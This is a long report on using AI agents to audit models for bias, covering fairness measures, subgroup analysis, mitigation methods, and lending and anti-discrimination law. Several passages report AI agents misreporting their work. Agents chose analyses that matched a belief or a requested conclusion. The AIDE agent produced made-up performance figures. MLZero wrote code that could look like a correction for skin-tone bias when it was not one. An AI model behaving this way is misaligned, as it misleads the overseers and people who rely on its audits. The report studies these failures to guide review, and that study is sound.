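Even after the target is chosen, the choice of fairness measure can change whether an audit finds bias. Suppose the lender's model approves or rejects applicants in two new groups of 100, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B are creditworthy. These shares are the groups' *base rates*.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
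| Creditworthy | 50 | 20 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 10 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Precision (share of approved who are creditworthy) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

The model is perfectly fair by equalized odds, because both error rates match across the groups. It is not fair by statistical parity, because it approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64. Group B appears to be favored when fairness is measured by precision, because half of its approved applicants are not creditworthy, compared with a fifth in group A.

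In FairAgent, a language model suggests the fairness measure. These decisions would have a demographic parity gap of 0.18 but an equalized odds gap of zero, so with a limit of 0.05, the audited model would fail under the first measure and pass under the second.

The lender cannot adjust its decisions to satisfy all three measures. If it approved 50 people in group B to match group A, at least 30 of them would not be creditworthy, and precision in group B would fall to 40% at best. Chouldechova gives an equation that shows what would happen if the lender equalised precision instead. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates:

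FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To reach a precision of 80% while keeping its true positive rate at 80%, group B would need a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 5%. The lender would then approve 4 of the 80 uncreditworthy applicants instead of 16. Only 20 people in group B would get loans, and the ratio of approval rates would drop from 0.64 to 0.40.

The equation also shows that the conflict is general. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, unless the model makes no false positive errors or finds no true positives. This explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk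 rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, equal precision and equal true positive rates would by themselves make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

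- Calibration within groups: of the people who get a score of 0.7, 70% in each group turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for everyone else.

All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Getting close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies regardless of how the scores are computed, so a more capable agent cannot avoid this constraint.

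Some other fairness criteria can be met together. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), a score can be calibrated in each group and also be equally good in each group at ranking positive cases above negative ones. The paper recommends these two criteria for risk scores and rejects the requirement that score distributions match among people with the same outcome. That position is reasonable for a score that informs a doctor, but the lender has to turn scores into approvals, which brings back the conflict between error rates and precision.

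### Which mistake does more harm

The theorems establish that somebody has to choose. A practical way to do so is to consider what each kind of mistake costs the people who suffer it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people from each of two groups for a disease, and 100 people in each group have it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill but missed | 10 | 25 |
| Healthy but called back for more tests | 90 | 45 |

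Group B has the lower true positive rate (75% against 90%), and group A has the higher false positive rate (10% against 5%). If a missed case does as much harm as 20 unnecessary call-backs, the total harm is 10 × 20 + 90 = 290 in group A, which has 10 missed cases and 90 unnecessary call-backs, and 25 × 20 + 45 = 545 in group B. The clinic should then compare true positive rates and worry about group B.

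Now suppose the same counts came from a fraud check that suspends people's benefits while it investigates them. Missing a fraudster does the group's members very little harm, while an honest person whose benefits are suspended may be unable to pay the rent. If a missed case does half as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 95 for group A and 57.5 for group B, so the auditor should compare false positive rates and worry about group A.

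The break-even point is where one missed case counts as much as three false alarms. Real estimates can fall on both sides of that point. For recidivism tools, Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The two mistakes also harm different people, since a missed reoffender may harm the public and a false alarm harms the defendant. An agent can calculate the totals for any ratio, but the table gives it no basis for picking one. Using average odds difference avoids the choice only by giving both error rates equal weight.

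The choice of fairness measure also depends on the quality of the target. Equal opportunity difference assumes that the target correctly records who deserved a loan. If the lender used to charge women higher interest, and more of them fell behind as a result, their missed payments would count as evidence that they were less creditworthy. Statistical parity does not use the target. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

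This is a reason to distrust an agent that chooses a fairness measure only by its textbook definition, as the clinical agents at Cedars-Sinai largely did. In some fields the law prescribes a measure, but a lender may still need a second one to find out who is hurt by its mistakes.

### Pooled results can hide disparities

An agent also has to decide whether to calculate a measure once for the whole table or separately for each job, branch or product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The study draws on about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, scored between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the company's models recommended or rejected them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

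Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of these rates, called the impact ratio, is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a guide. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.32%. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people.

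Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
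| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The pooled ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the ratio for finance is 0.60.

Coarser categories still hid adverse impact in the real data. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, nearly all the ratios were above 0.8. In computing and mathematical jobs, for instance, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, although 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact.

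The findings have limits. Fewer than half of the applicants had stated their race, the data come from one vendor, and such a disparity can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Testing hundreds of positions also produces some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard correction for these, which lowered the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. An agent that splits a table into many parts should apply a similar correction and state how many parts it tested.

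Pooling can also create a gap that does not exist in any of the parts. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applications for car loans and 20% of those for business loans, with no difference between women and men. If 80 of 100 women apply for business loans and 80 of 100 men for car loans, the pooled approval rates are 28% and 52%. Analysing each type of loan separately would show no gap, and it would be right to clear the lender unless its staff had been steering women towards business loans. The lender therefore needs both results and someone who knows how applicants end up with each product.

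Mitigation involves the same choice of where to apply a method. Ding and colleagues found that training a model on the whole United States gave very different results from training one for each state, and that the effects of fairness methods varied greatly between states.

### The same table, analysed many times

Each choice so far has several defensible answers, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology that runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports the whole range of results. They used US census data to predict who has public health insurance. Nine model design decisions, such as how to group ages and whether to leave out race, gave 61,440 combinations.

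Simson and colleagues also varied how they evaluated a finished model. An auditor could compare racial groups separately or as majority against minority, keep or drop small groups, and use everybody or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. These choices give 28 ways to score one model with the same fairness measure, and they found that the scores could differ vastly. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing the model or the measure.

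Agents make this sort of search easy, and their results vary even when nobody is searching. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that six language models gave different results on one data analysis task when run repeatedly with identical settings. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, though, and an agent that can see and fix its errors might be more consistent.

Bertran and colleagues tested full agents on three datasets, one of which concerns discrimination, specifically whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had analysed that dataset years earlier, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The agents ran on four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each received the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They still reached opposite conclusions on all three datasets,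 even among the 67% of runs that passed an automated validity check.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Bertran and colleagues told some agents to doubt the hypothesis and others to find the strongest possible support for it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

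In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that giving an agent a belief could influence the result it reported. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short description of an opinion, such as being for or against immigration, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing effects of immigration on support for the welfare state. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

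Reviewers would have struggled to spot this from the results. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Panels of three human experts checked a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel agreed in 78% of cases. The experts saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 models the agent had discarded.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports more reassuring results on a similar question about immigration and social policy. Over 20 runs each, Claude Code and Codex used widely varying methods, but their estimates stayed close to the consensus of human researchers. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not the average estimate or the final verdicts. The rule that turned estimates into a verdict was the weak point. Miao and colleagues' agents may have been easier to sway because each had 100 results to choose from.

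The evidence is therefore mixed on whether a hint of opinion biases an agent, but explicit pressure clearly can. A lender that asks an agent to "confirm that our lending is fair" is closer to applying explicit pressure than it may realise. It would do better to ask how large the gap is and to keep the complete log of what the agent tried.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* to expose such selection. It is the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If agents ran 200 defensible analyses of the lender's data and only four found a gap as small as the one in its report, the m-value would be 4/200 = 0.02, and a regulator would have good reason to ask why the lender chose that analysis.

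The result depends on which analyses count as plausible. The lists of choices that researchers draw up in advance tend to be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the prepared list, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

Repeating an audit also cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares. If two hundred audits of the hospital program had all used the cost column, they would probably all have found it fair. But a precise specification reduces unnecessary variation. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

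### What a person has to settle first

The agent can draft answers to the following questions, but someone who knows the system's purpose should approve them before the agent calculates any disparity. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

1. What is the system supposed to achieve, and which column stands in for that goal? The lender might want to find people who will repay, and have only a record of late payments. The answer should include any reason why the column could be less accurate for one group.
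2. If the target has a cut-off, where does it come from? "Other papers use it" is not a sufficient reason.
3. Which value of the target is good for the person, given what happens to them next?
4. Who suffers from each kind of mistake, and roughly how many of one would be as bad as one of the other? A range is enough if the conclusion is the same at both ends.
5. Which measure will decide whether the gap is acceptable, and what is the limit? The agent should still print the others, with the base rate of each group beside them.
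6. Should the agent compare people within each job, branch or product, across all of them, or both?
7. Which choices remain open, and how many times will the agent repeat the audit with different answers to them? If some of the runs exceed the limit and others do not, the report should give that range instead of a single pass or fail.

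## Choosing the model's inputs and a mitigation method

After the lender decides what to predict and how to measure disparity, an agent has to choose which columns the model may learn from. If the disparity is then too large, the agent also has to choose a method to reduce it. Without human guidance, language models tend to include the sensitive columns among the inputs.

### Sensitive columns as inputs

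Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to write programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness, income and reoffending. Most were open models from 2024 and 2025, and one was OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They used 50 differently worded prompts for each of seven datasets. Each prompt described the available columns without showing any data and told the model to use only the useful ones. The columns included three useless ones: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number.

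LLMs prompted to write a program that trains a model included the average sensitive column as an input 87.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% when prompted to write a set of if-statements. These figures come from the abstract, and those in the body of the paper differ slightly. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive columns but only 11.0% of the useless ones, so it was clearly selecting among columns.

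Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for useful columns, and race or age often helps predict an outcome. The format probably matters too, because each column used in an if-statement needs its own rule, while a training program only needs the column's name in a list. On crime data, as the number of other columns rose from 5 to 90, Llama's use of sensitive columns fell from 90% to 20% in if-statements but only from 95% to 93% in training programs.

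General warnings did little. Averaging the results for nine of the models gives the following:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Sensitive columns used | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 88% | 71–99% |
| Avoid biased code | 90% | 74–99% |
| Avoid biased code, and think step by step | 82% | 67–99% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 66% | 38–95% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 58% | 40–98% |

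Naming the columns to leave out worked far better. When the prompt listed race, sex, age and a few others, Llama's use of them fell from 89.1% to 4.2% and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 78.7% to 2.9%. The much smaller CodeGemma 7B still used them 76.2% of the time. Newer models presumably follow such instructions more reliably, but the lender doesn't have to rely on this. Ordinary code can compare the finished program's inputs with an approved list and stop the run if it finds an extra column.

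### What leaving out a column achieves

Bui and colleagues count a risk of discrimination whenever a program uses a sensitive column as an input. Their standard is *fairness through unawareness*, the principle that a model is fair as long as it never sees the sensitive attribute. They checked 180 programs by hand and found that all of them used the columns as ordinary predictors, not as part of a fairness method. However, fairness through unawareness is a weak test of whether a lender treats people fairly.

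Suppose the loan table also records working hours, and that 40 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men work full-time. A model that does not use sex as an input approves 60% of full-time workers and 10% of part-time workers. It approves 24 + 6 = 30 women and 48 + 2 = 50 men, so the gap in approval rates is 0.20, the same as the lender's present gap. Changing "woman" to "man" in a row would not change the model's decision, so a test that flips the sex column would not detect this gap.

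Leaving out a column can also make predictions worse for the group it was meant to protect. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men with the same criminal record reoffend. A model without the sex column has to give all 200 people a risk of 40%, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. Whether a court should use the more accurate figures is a legal and moral question, but the agent should at least report the difference.

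Whether to keep a proxy is a separate decision. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of years of experience in a hiring model, which is likely to correlate with age but also helps predict who can do the job. When the agent finds a candidate proxy, it can train the model with and without that column and report the accuracy and the gap each time. If dropping working hours barely lowers accuracy and halves the gap, the lender has little reason to keep the column. If accuracy falls sharply, someone who knows the business has to judge whether the column measures ability to repay.

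The audit needs the sensitive column even if the model doesn't use it. An agent told not to use sex may simply delete it from the whole table, but then nobody can calculate the gap between the sexes. The agent should remove the column from the model's inputs and keep it in a separate file, matched by row number.

### What speaks for each kind of method

As the loan table showed, reweighing changes the training data, adversarial training changes how the model learns, and reject option classification changes its predictions. Li and colleagues tested eight conventional methods on six tasks, averaging over four types of prediction model. Some of their results for groups defined by sex were:

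| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: statistical parity | Adult: equal opportunity | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: statistical parity | COMPAS: equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.646 | 0.284 | 0.221 |
| Correlation tuning (before training) | 0.845 | 0.133 | 0.028 | 0.651 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| Adversarial training (during) | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.650 | 0.348 | 0.269 |
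| Equalized odds processing (after) | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.609 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Reject option classification (after) | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 | 0.647 | 0.057 | 0.042 |

(Correlation tuning weakens the statistical link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome in the training data. Equalized odds processing changes some predictions until the groups' error rates are similar.)

Adversarial training cut the statistical parity difference on Adult by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the equal opportunity difference. On COMPAS, it made both worse. An agent that tuned the Adult model for statistical parity and reported only that measure would show a large improvement and omit the increase in equal opportunity difference.

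Reject option classification lowered accuracy by seven percentage points on Adult but did not lower it on COMPAS. Whether it performed worse on Adult is debatable, because balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.768 to 0.781. The method predicted a high income for more people, so it found more of the high earners but also produced more false positives. Because results vary this much between datasets, an agent should test several methods on the lender's own data rather than choose one by its reputation.

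There are still reasons to try methods that change the data first. They work with any type of model, and after reweighing, which is one such method, the finished model does not need an applicant's sex as an input. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods and found reweighing among the steadiest. Reweighing lowered accuracy by only 0.2% on average, whether it dealt with one protected attribute or two.

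Methods that act during training let the developer set the balance between accuracy and fairness directly, but they require control of the training program. Adversarial training can also fail on a single run, as probably happened to FairAgent on the Law School data.

Among methods that only adjust a model's predictions, equalized odds processing performed best in the comparison by Chen, Sarro and colleagues. When they applied it to two attributes at once, it reduced the largest gap between combined groups in 85.0% of their tests. But to use either this method or reject option classification, a lender needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid using that information.

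### When an agent picks the method itself

In the skin cancer experiment by Richter and colleagues, two agents had to choose and program a method. One of them, AIDE, applied fairness methods in every run only when the instructions suggested some. The results may not carry over to current agents that audit tables, because the experiment used annotated images instead of a table of applicants and relied on models of the GPT-4.1 generation.

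The other agent, Amazon's MLZero, used the skin-tone label as a model input in about half of its programs when the instructions did not mention fairness. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern. When told to be fair towards skin tone, MLZero still used the label as an input, and it reweighted malignant against benign images without regard to skin tone. A reviewer who searched the code for the word "weight" might have assumed that the program corrected for skin-tone bias. Even when the instructions listed possible methods, only two of MLZero's seven programs reweighted by skin tone.

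The correct interventions did not help either. The near-random results on the darkest skin suggest that the model learned little from those images that separates the two classes. Reweighting makes errors on them count for more in training, but it doesn't add information to the images.

One program written by people was far fairer than any of the agents' programs. Its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicate and noisy images. During training they saved several versions of the model and kept one that balanced overall performance against the gap between skin tones. An agent auditing a table could select its model the same way, since it usually trains many candidates and has to keep one.

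Some of AIDE's reports contained made-up performance figures because the main part of the script never ran. Many of its scripts kept that part in a block that Python runs only when the file is started directly, and AIDE started them another way. Richter and colleagues had to patch AIDE to fix this. A reviewer who reads only the report cannot detect such a failure, so separate code should recalculate every figure from the saved predictions.

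### Leaving the predictions to conventional models

A language model could predict each outcome itself instead of using the training program. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They turned each row into a sentence and gave the model 16 rows with known outcomes as examples. They compared eight ways of choosing or altering those examples with the eight conventional methods.

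Averaged over the six tasks, the conventional methods left a statistical parity difference 48.3% smaller and an equal opportunity difference 59.6% smaller than the prompt-based methods did, and they were 11.1% more accurate. On a table of credit-card customers, the prompt-based methods averaged an accuracy of about 0.67. Only 22.1% of those customers defaulted, so predicting "no default" for everybody would have given an accuracy of about 0.78 with no disparity.

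In one exception, GPT-4o-mini had a statistical parity difference of 0.015 between women and men on COMPAS when its examples were balanced by sex and outcome, lower than any conventional method achieved. But when the same approach was used to balance the examples by race, the difference between racial groups was 0.551, about twice that of a conventional model without mitigation.

Stronger models did not reverse the result. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the Adult dataset, with groups defined by sex. The models' average accuracy was 0.766, compared with 0.834 for the conventional methods. Always predicting a low income would have been right about three-quarters of the time. Models have improved since then, but 16 examples give them far less to learn from than the tens of thousands of rows used to train a conventional model.

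Fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself using the full training table, removed most of the difference. The fine-tuned models were significantly more accurate than the conventional ones in some tests but not significantly fairer in any. Each method cost an average of $8.32 per task and took an average of 1.1 hours to train, while logistic regression can do the same job on a laptop.

Li and colleagues attribute the good results that earlier studies reported for prompting to those studies' test data, which contained equal numbers of people from each group with each outcome. Groups A and B in the previous section show how such data can hide a gap in approvals. The model had the same true positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (20%) in both groups, so the gap of 0.18 came entirely from the groups' different base rates. In a test set where half of each group is creditworthy, the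 same model approves 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of each group, and the gap disappears.

The effect was large on Adult, where the prompt-based methods had an average statistical parity difference between women and men of 0.074 on balanced test sets and 0.162 on random samples. The equal opportunity difference hardly changed (0.093 and 0.089), as expected, because it is calculated only from people with the favourable outcome. By race, the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.090 to 0.172, but a random sample of 512 rows contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so chance may explain much of that increase.

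The agent should call tested algorithms from a library such as AIF360 or Fairlearn and use them to make the predictions. The lender can then rerun the model on the same applicant and get the same answer, which it cannot count on when an LLM makes the prediction from a prompt.

### Groups that the mitigation ignores

Reducing the gap between women and men can widen the gap between racial groups. Suppose the lender's 200 applicants consist of four groups of 50, and that a method changes only decisions near the cut-off:

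| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Non-white men | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| White women | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Non-white women | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Gap by sex | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gap by race | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reject option classification can close the gap by sex while doubling the gap by race and leaving non-white women no better off. Chen, Sarro and colleagues say the method did so much harm in their experiments because it changes decisions near the cut-off, where people who belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group tend to score.

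They applied each of the 11 methods to one attribute and measured what happened to another. Fairness on the ignored attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios on average, with these extremes:

| Method | Ignored attribute got worse | Significantly worse, with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial rows) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier (acts during training) | 81.7% | 69.2% |
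| Reweighing | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The percentages in the first column are less alarming than they look, because a method with no effect on fairness for the ignored attribute would still appear to worsen it about half the time through random variation. This is probably the case for reweighing. The second column is more informative. On average, 29.1% of the scenarios showed a large effect, where "large" describes how consistently the repeated runs differed, not how many people lost out.

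The credit-card dataset, one of the five, deserves caution because Chen, Sarro and colleagues list "default" as the favourable label, although customers don't benefit from being predicted to miss a payment. If their programs used that setting, reject option classification would have predicted default for more people in the disadvantaged group. This dataset also had the most frequent side effects, in 84.1% of scenarios when the methods targeted sex and 76.5% when they targeted age.

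Newer methods seem to do less harm. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which introduced correlation tuning, reports that this method and three other recent ones worsened bias on the ignored attribute by no more than 5%. Fair-SMOTE and a related method again worsened it much more.

The better remedy is to give the method every attribute that matters at once. If an agent reweighs the table for sex and then for race, the second set of weights may undo the first. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues included both attributes from the start, reweighing reduced the largest gap between combined groups in 90.0% of the scenarios they tested, but reject option classification did so in only 6.7%. Handling a second attribute raised the average loss of accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.4%, but the loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, so a reviewer who sees only accuracy may miss part of the drop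 in performance.

### Who gains and who loses

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better, the better-off group does worse, or both. The lender could approve 50%, 40% or 30% of both women and men, and the statistical parity difference would be zero each time. At 30%, 20 men lose their loans and no woman gains one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it harms the better-off group without directly benefiting the worse-off one.

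Earlier studies had found levelling down in work on images and text. To see whether it also happens with tables, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, ran eight methods on 32 tasks, each with one sensitive attribute. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% of the 256 combinations and fell in 3.1%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. Mitigation therefore mostly moved favourable outcomes from one group to the other, though the averages differ by method:

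| | Selection rate: advantaged | Selection rate: disadvantaged | True positive rate: advantaged | True positive rate: disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.489 | 0.348 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Reweighing | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| Adversarial training | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Equalized odds processing | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.660 | 0.631 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.462 | 0.397 | 0.669 | 0.687 |

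Adversarial training narrowed the average difference in selection rates by about 0.03, and roughly four-fifths of that came from selecting fewer people in the advantaged group. Equalized odds processing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by a similar amount but raised the disadvantaged group's rate far more. The two gaps alone don't show how each group's rate changed.

More approvals are not always a benefit. The methods also raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate in 60.9% of combinations, which Chen, Li and colleagues treat as a further advantage because the group's members receive more favourable outcomes. That may be right for a place on a training course, but a borrower who gets a loan and cannot repay it may end up worse off than one the lender refused.

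Whether anybody has to lose depends partly on the lender's budget. If it can make only 80 loans, every extra loan to a woman is one fewer to a man. If it can lend more, it can apply the mitigation method to the disadvantaged group only and leave everyone else with the original model. When Chen, Li and colleagues tried this, the advantaged group kept its benefits, and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average than when they applied the method to everybody. The drawback is that the lender would have to use one model for women and another for men.

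### Legal limits on using group membership

Many mitigation methods come from research on public datasets, where there is no risk of a lawsuit. In US lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits creditors from taking a prohibited basis, such as sex or race, into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). It makes a limited exception for age in statistically sound scoring systems.

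Reject option classification directly breaks this rule. In the earlier example, a woman with a score of 0.47 gets a loan and a man with 0.53 does not, purely because of their sex. Separate models for women and men have the same problem. FairAgent offers reject option classification, so a lender could accept the suggestion, see the gap shrink and not realise it was now breaking the law.

Reweighing is easier to defend because the finished model gives a woman and a man with the same inputs the same prediction. But the developer still used sex to weight the training examples, and a lawyer should decide whether that is acceptable. The agent should state exactly where its method uses the sensitive column.

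According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this test. The rule also bans or restricts special credit programmes for people of a particular race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. These changes make the choice more lopsided, because under Regulation B a US lender now takes less legal risk by leaving a gap in place than by using applicants' sex to close it.

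The changes may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged them in federal court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An agent that relies on its training data could easily give the old rule, and one that looks up the current text could miss the lawsuit.

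British law raises a similar obstacle. Waller and colleagues explain that direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The man with a score of 0.53 would seem to have a straightforward complaint.

In the European Union, amendments now in force widen the legal basis for processing "special categories" of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These categories include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the permission as exceptional and limited to biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

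The conditions for using sensitive data affect the choice of method. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company can use such data to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A lender could use ethnicity data to reweight its training table and then delete that data. A method that needs every future applicant's ethnicity seems hard to reconcile with the deletion requirement.

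### Comparing the model before and after

A before-and-after table should give counts for each group as well as gaps. After reweighing, the lender's might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy women approved | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Other women approved | 6 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Creditworthy men approved | 40 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Other men approved | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
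| Statistical parity difference | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% |

The table shows that women gained six loans and men lost four, and that three of those four men were creditworthy. These are net changes. If the new model also refused five women whom the old one had approved, it must have approved eleven other women, so the agent should list everyone whose decision changed.

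A crude baseline helps to judge whether a mitigation method is worth using. Fairea, a benchmarking tool that Chen, Sarro and colleagues used, replaces a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common outcome. In the loan table that outcome is "not creditworthy", which applies to 110 of the 200 applicants. If the lender replaced a random half of its predictions with refusals, it would approve 15% of women and 25% of men. The gap would fall to 0.10, and accuracy would fall to 67%, halfway between the model's original 79% and the 55% it would get by refusing everyone. Reweighing reached the same gap with an accuracy of 79%, so it clearly did better than the baseline.

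Many methods do not beat this baseline. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested 11 methods on two attributes at once, the methods beat it in only 52.4% of cases on average. In 18.4% of cases, they made both fairness and predictive performance worse.

Each measure's formula also needs checking, even when the agent took it from a published source. Waller and colleagues define the true positive rate as the share of positive *predictions* that are correct, which is precision. An agent that retrieved this definition could report a gap of 0.30 in true positive rates between groups A and B when the rates are equal.

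Before approving a mitigated model, a reviewer should also confirm the following:

- The agent tested both models on the same rows, which it had not used for training or tuning and had not rebalanced.
- The results cover every sensitive attribute and combination that the reviewer approved earlier, including those the method did not target.
- The agent repeated the comparison with several random splits and reported the spread. Chen, Sarro and colleagues used 20.
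- The list of inputs contains no column that the reviewer excluded, and the code applies the mitigation method to the right groups.
- The agent has stated whether the model will need each new applicant's group membership, and someone with legal responsibility has agreed to it.

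## What human reviewers catch, and what the law requires

A checklist only helps if the reviewer recognises a wrong proposal and knows what to put in its place. Plenty of software lets users make such changes. FairAgent's users can replace the columns, measure and method it chooses, and *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) describes several general data-analysis agents that let people edit a plan before or while the agent carries it out. The paper adds that agreeing on a threshold or a business definition with the user does not by itself test whether the choice is statistically appropriate.

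An override can also make an audit worse. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 20 of them wrong. The reviewer replaces 12 of the 20 and gets 9 of the replacements right, but also replaces 4 of the 80 good proposals with wrong ones. The number of wrong choices falls from 20 to 15. It would have fallen to 8 if every override had been right. No published study seems to report such counts for an agent that audits data for bias. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who checked other machine-made analyses, used fairness dashboards, or chose between applicants with advice from an AI system.

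### Analysts checking a finished analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check the work of Code Interpreter, an early data-analysis tool from OpenAI. The errors were subtle. In the paper's opening example, the tool counts units and reports that customers returned 5 items, but they returned only two different products.

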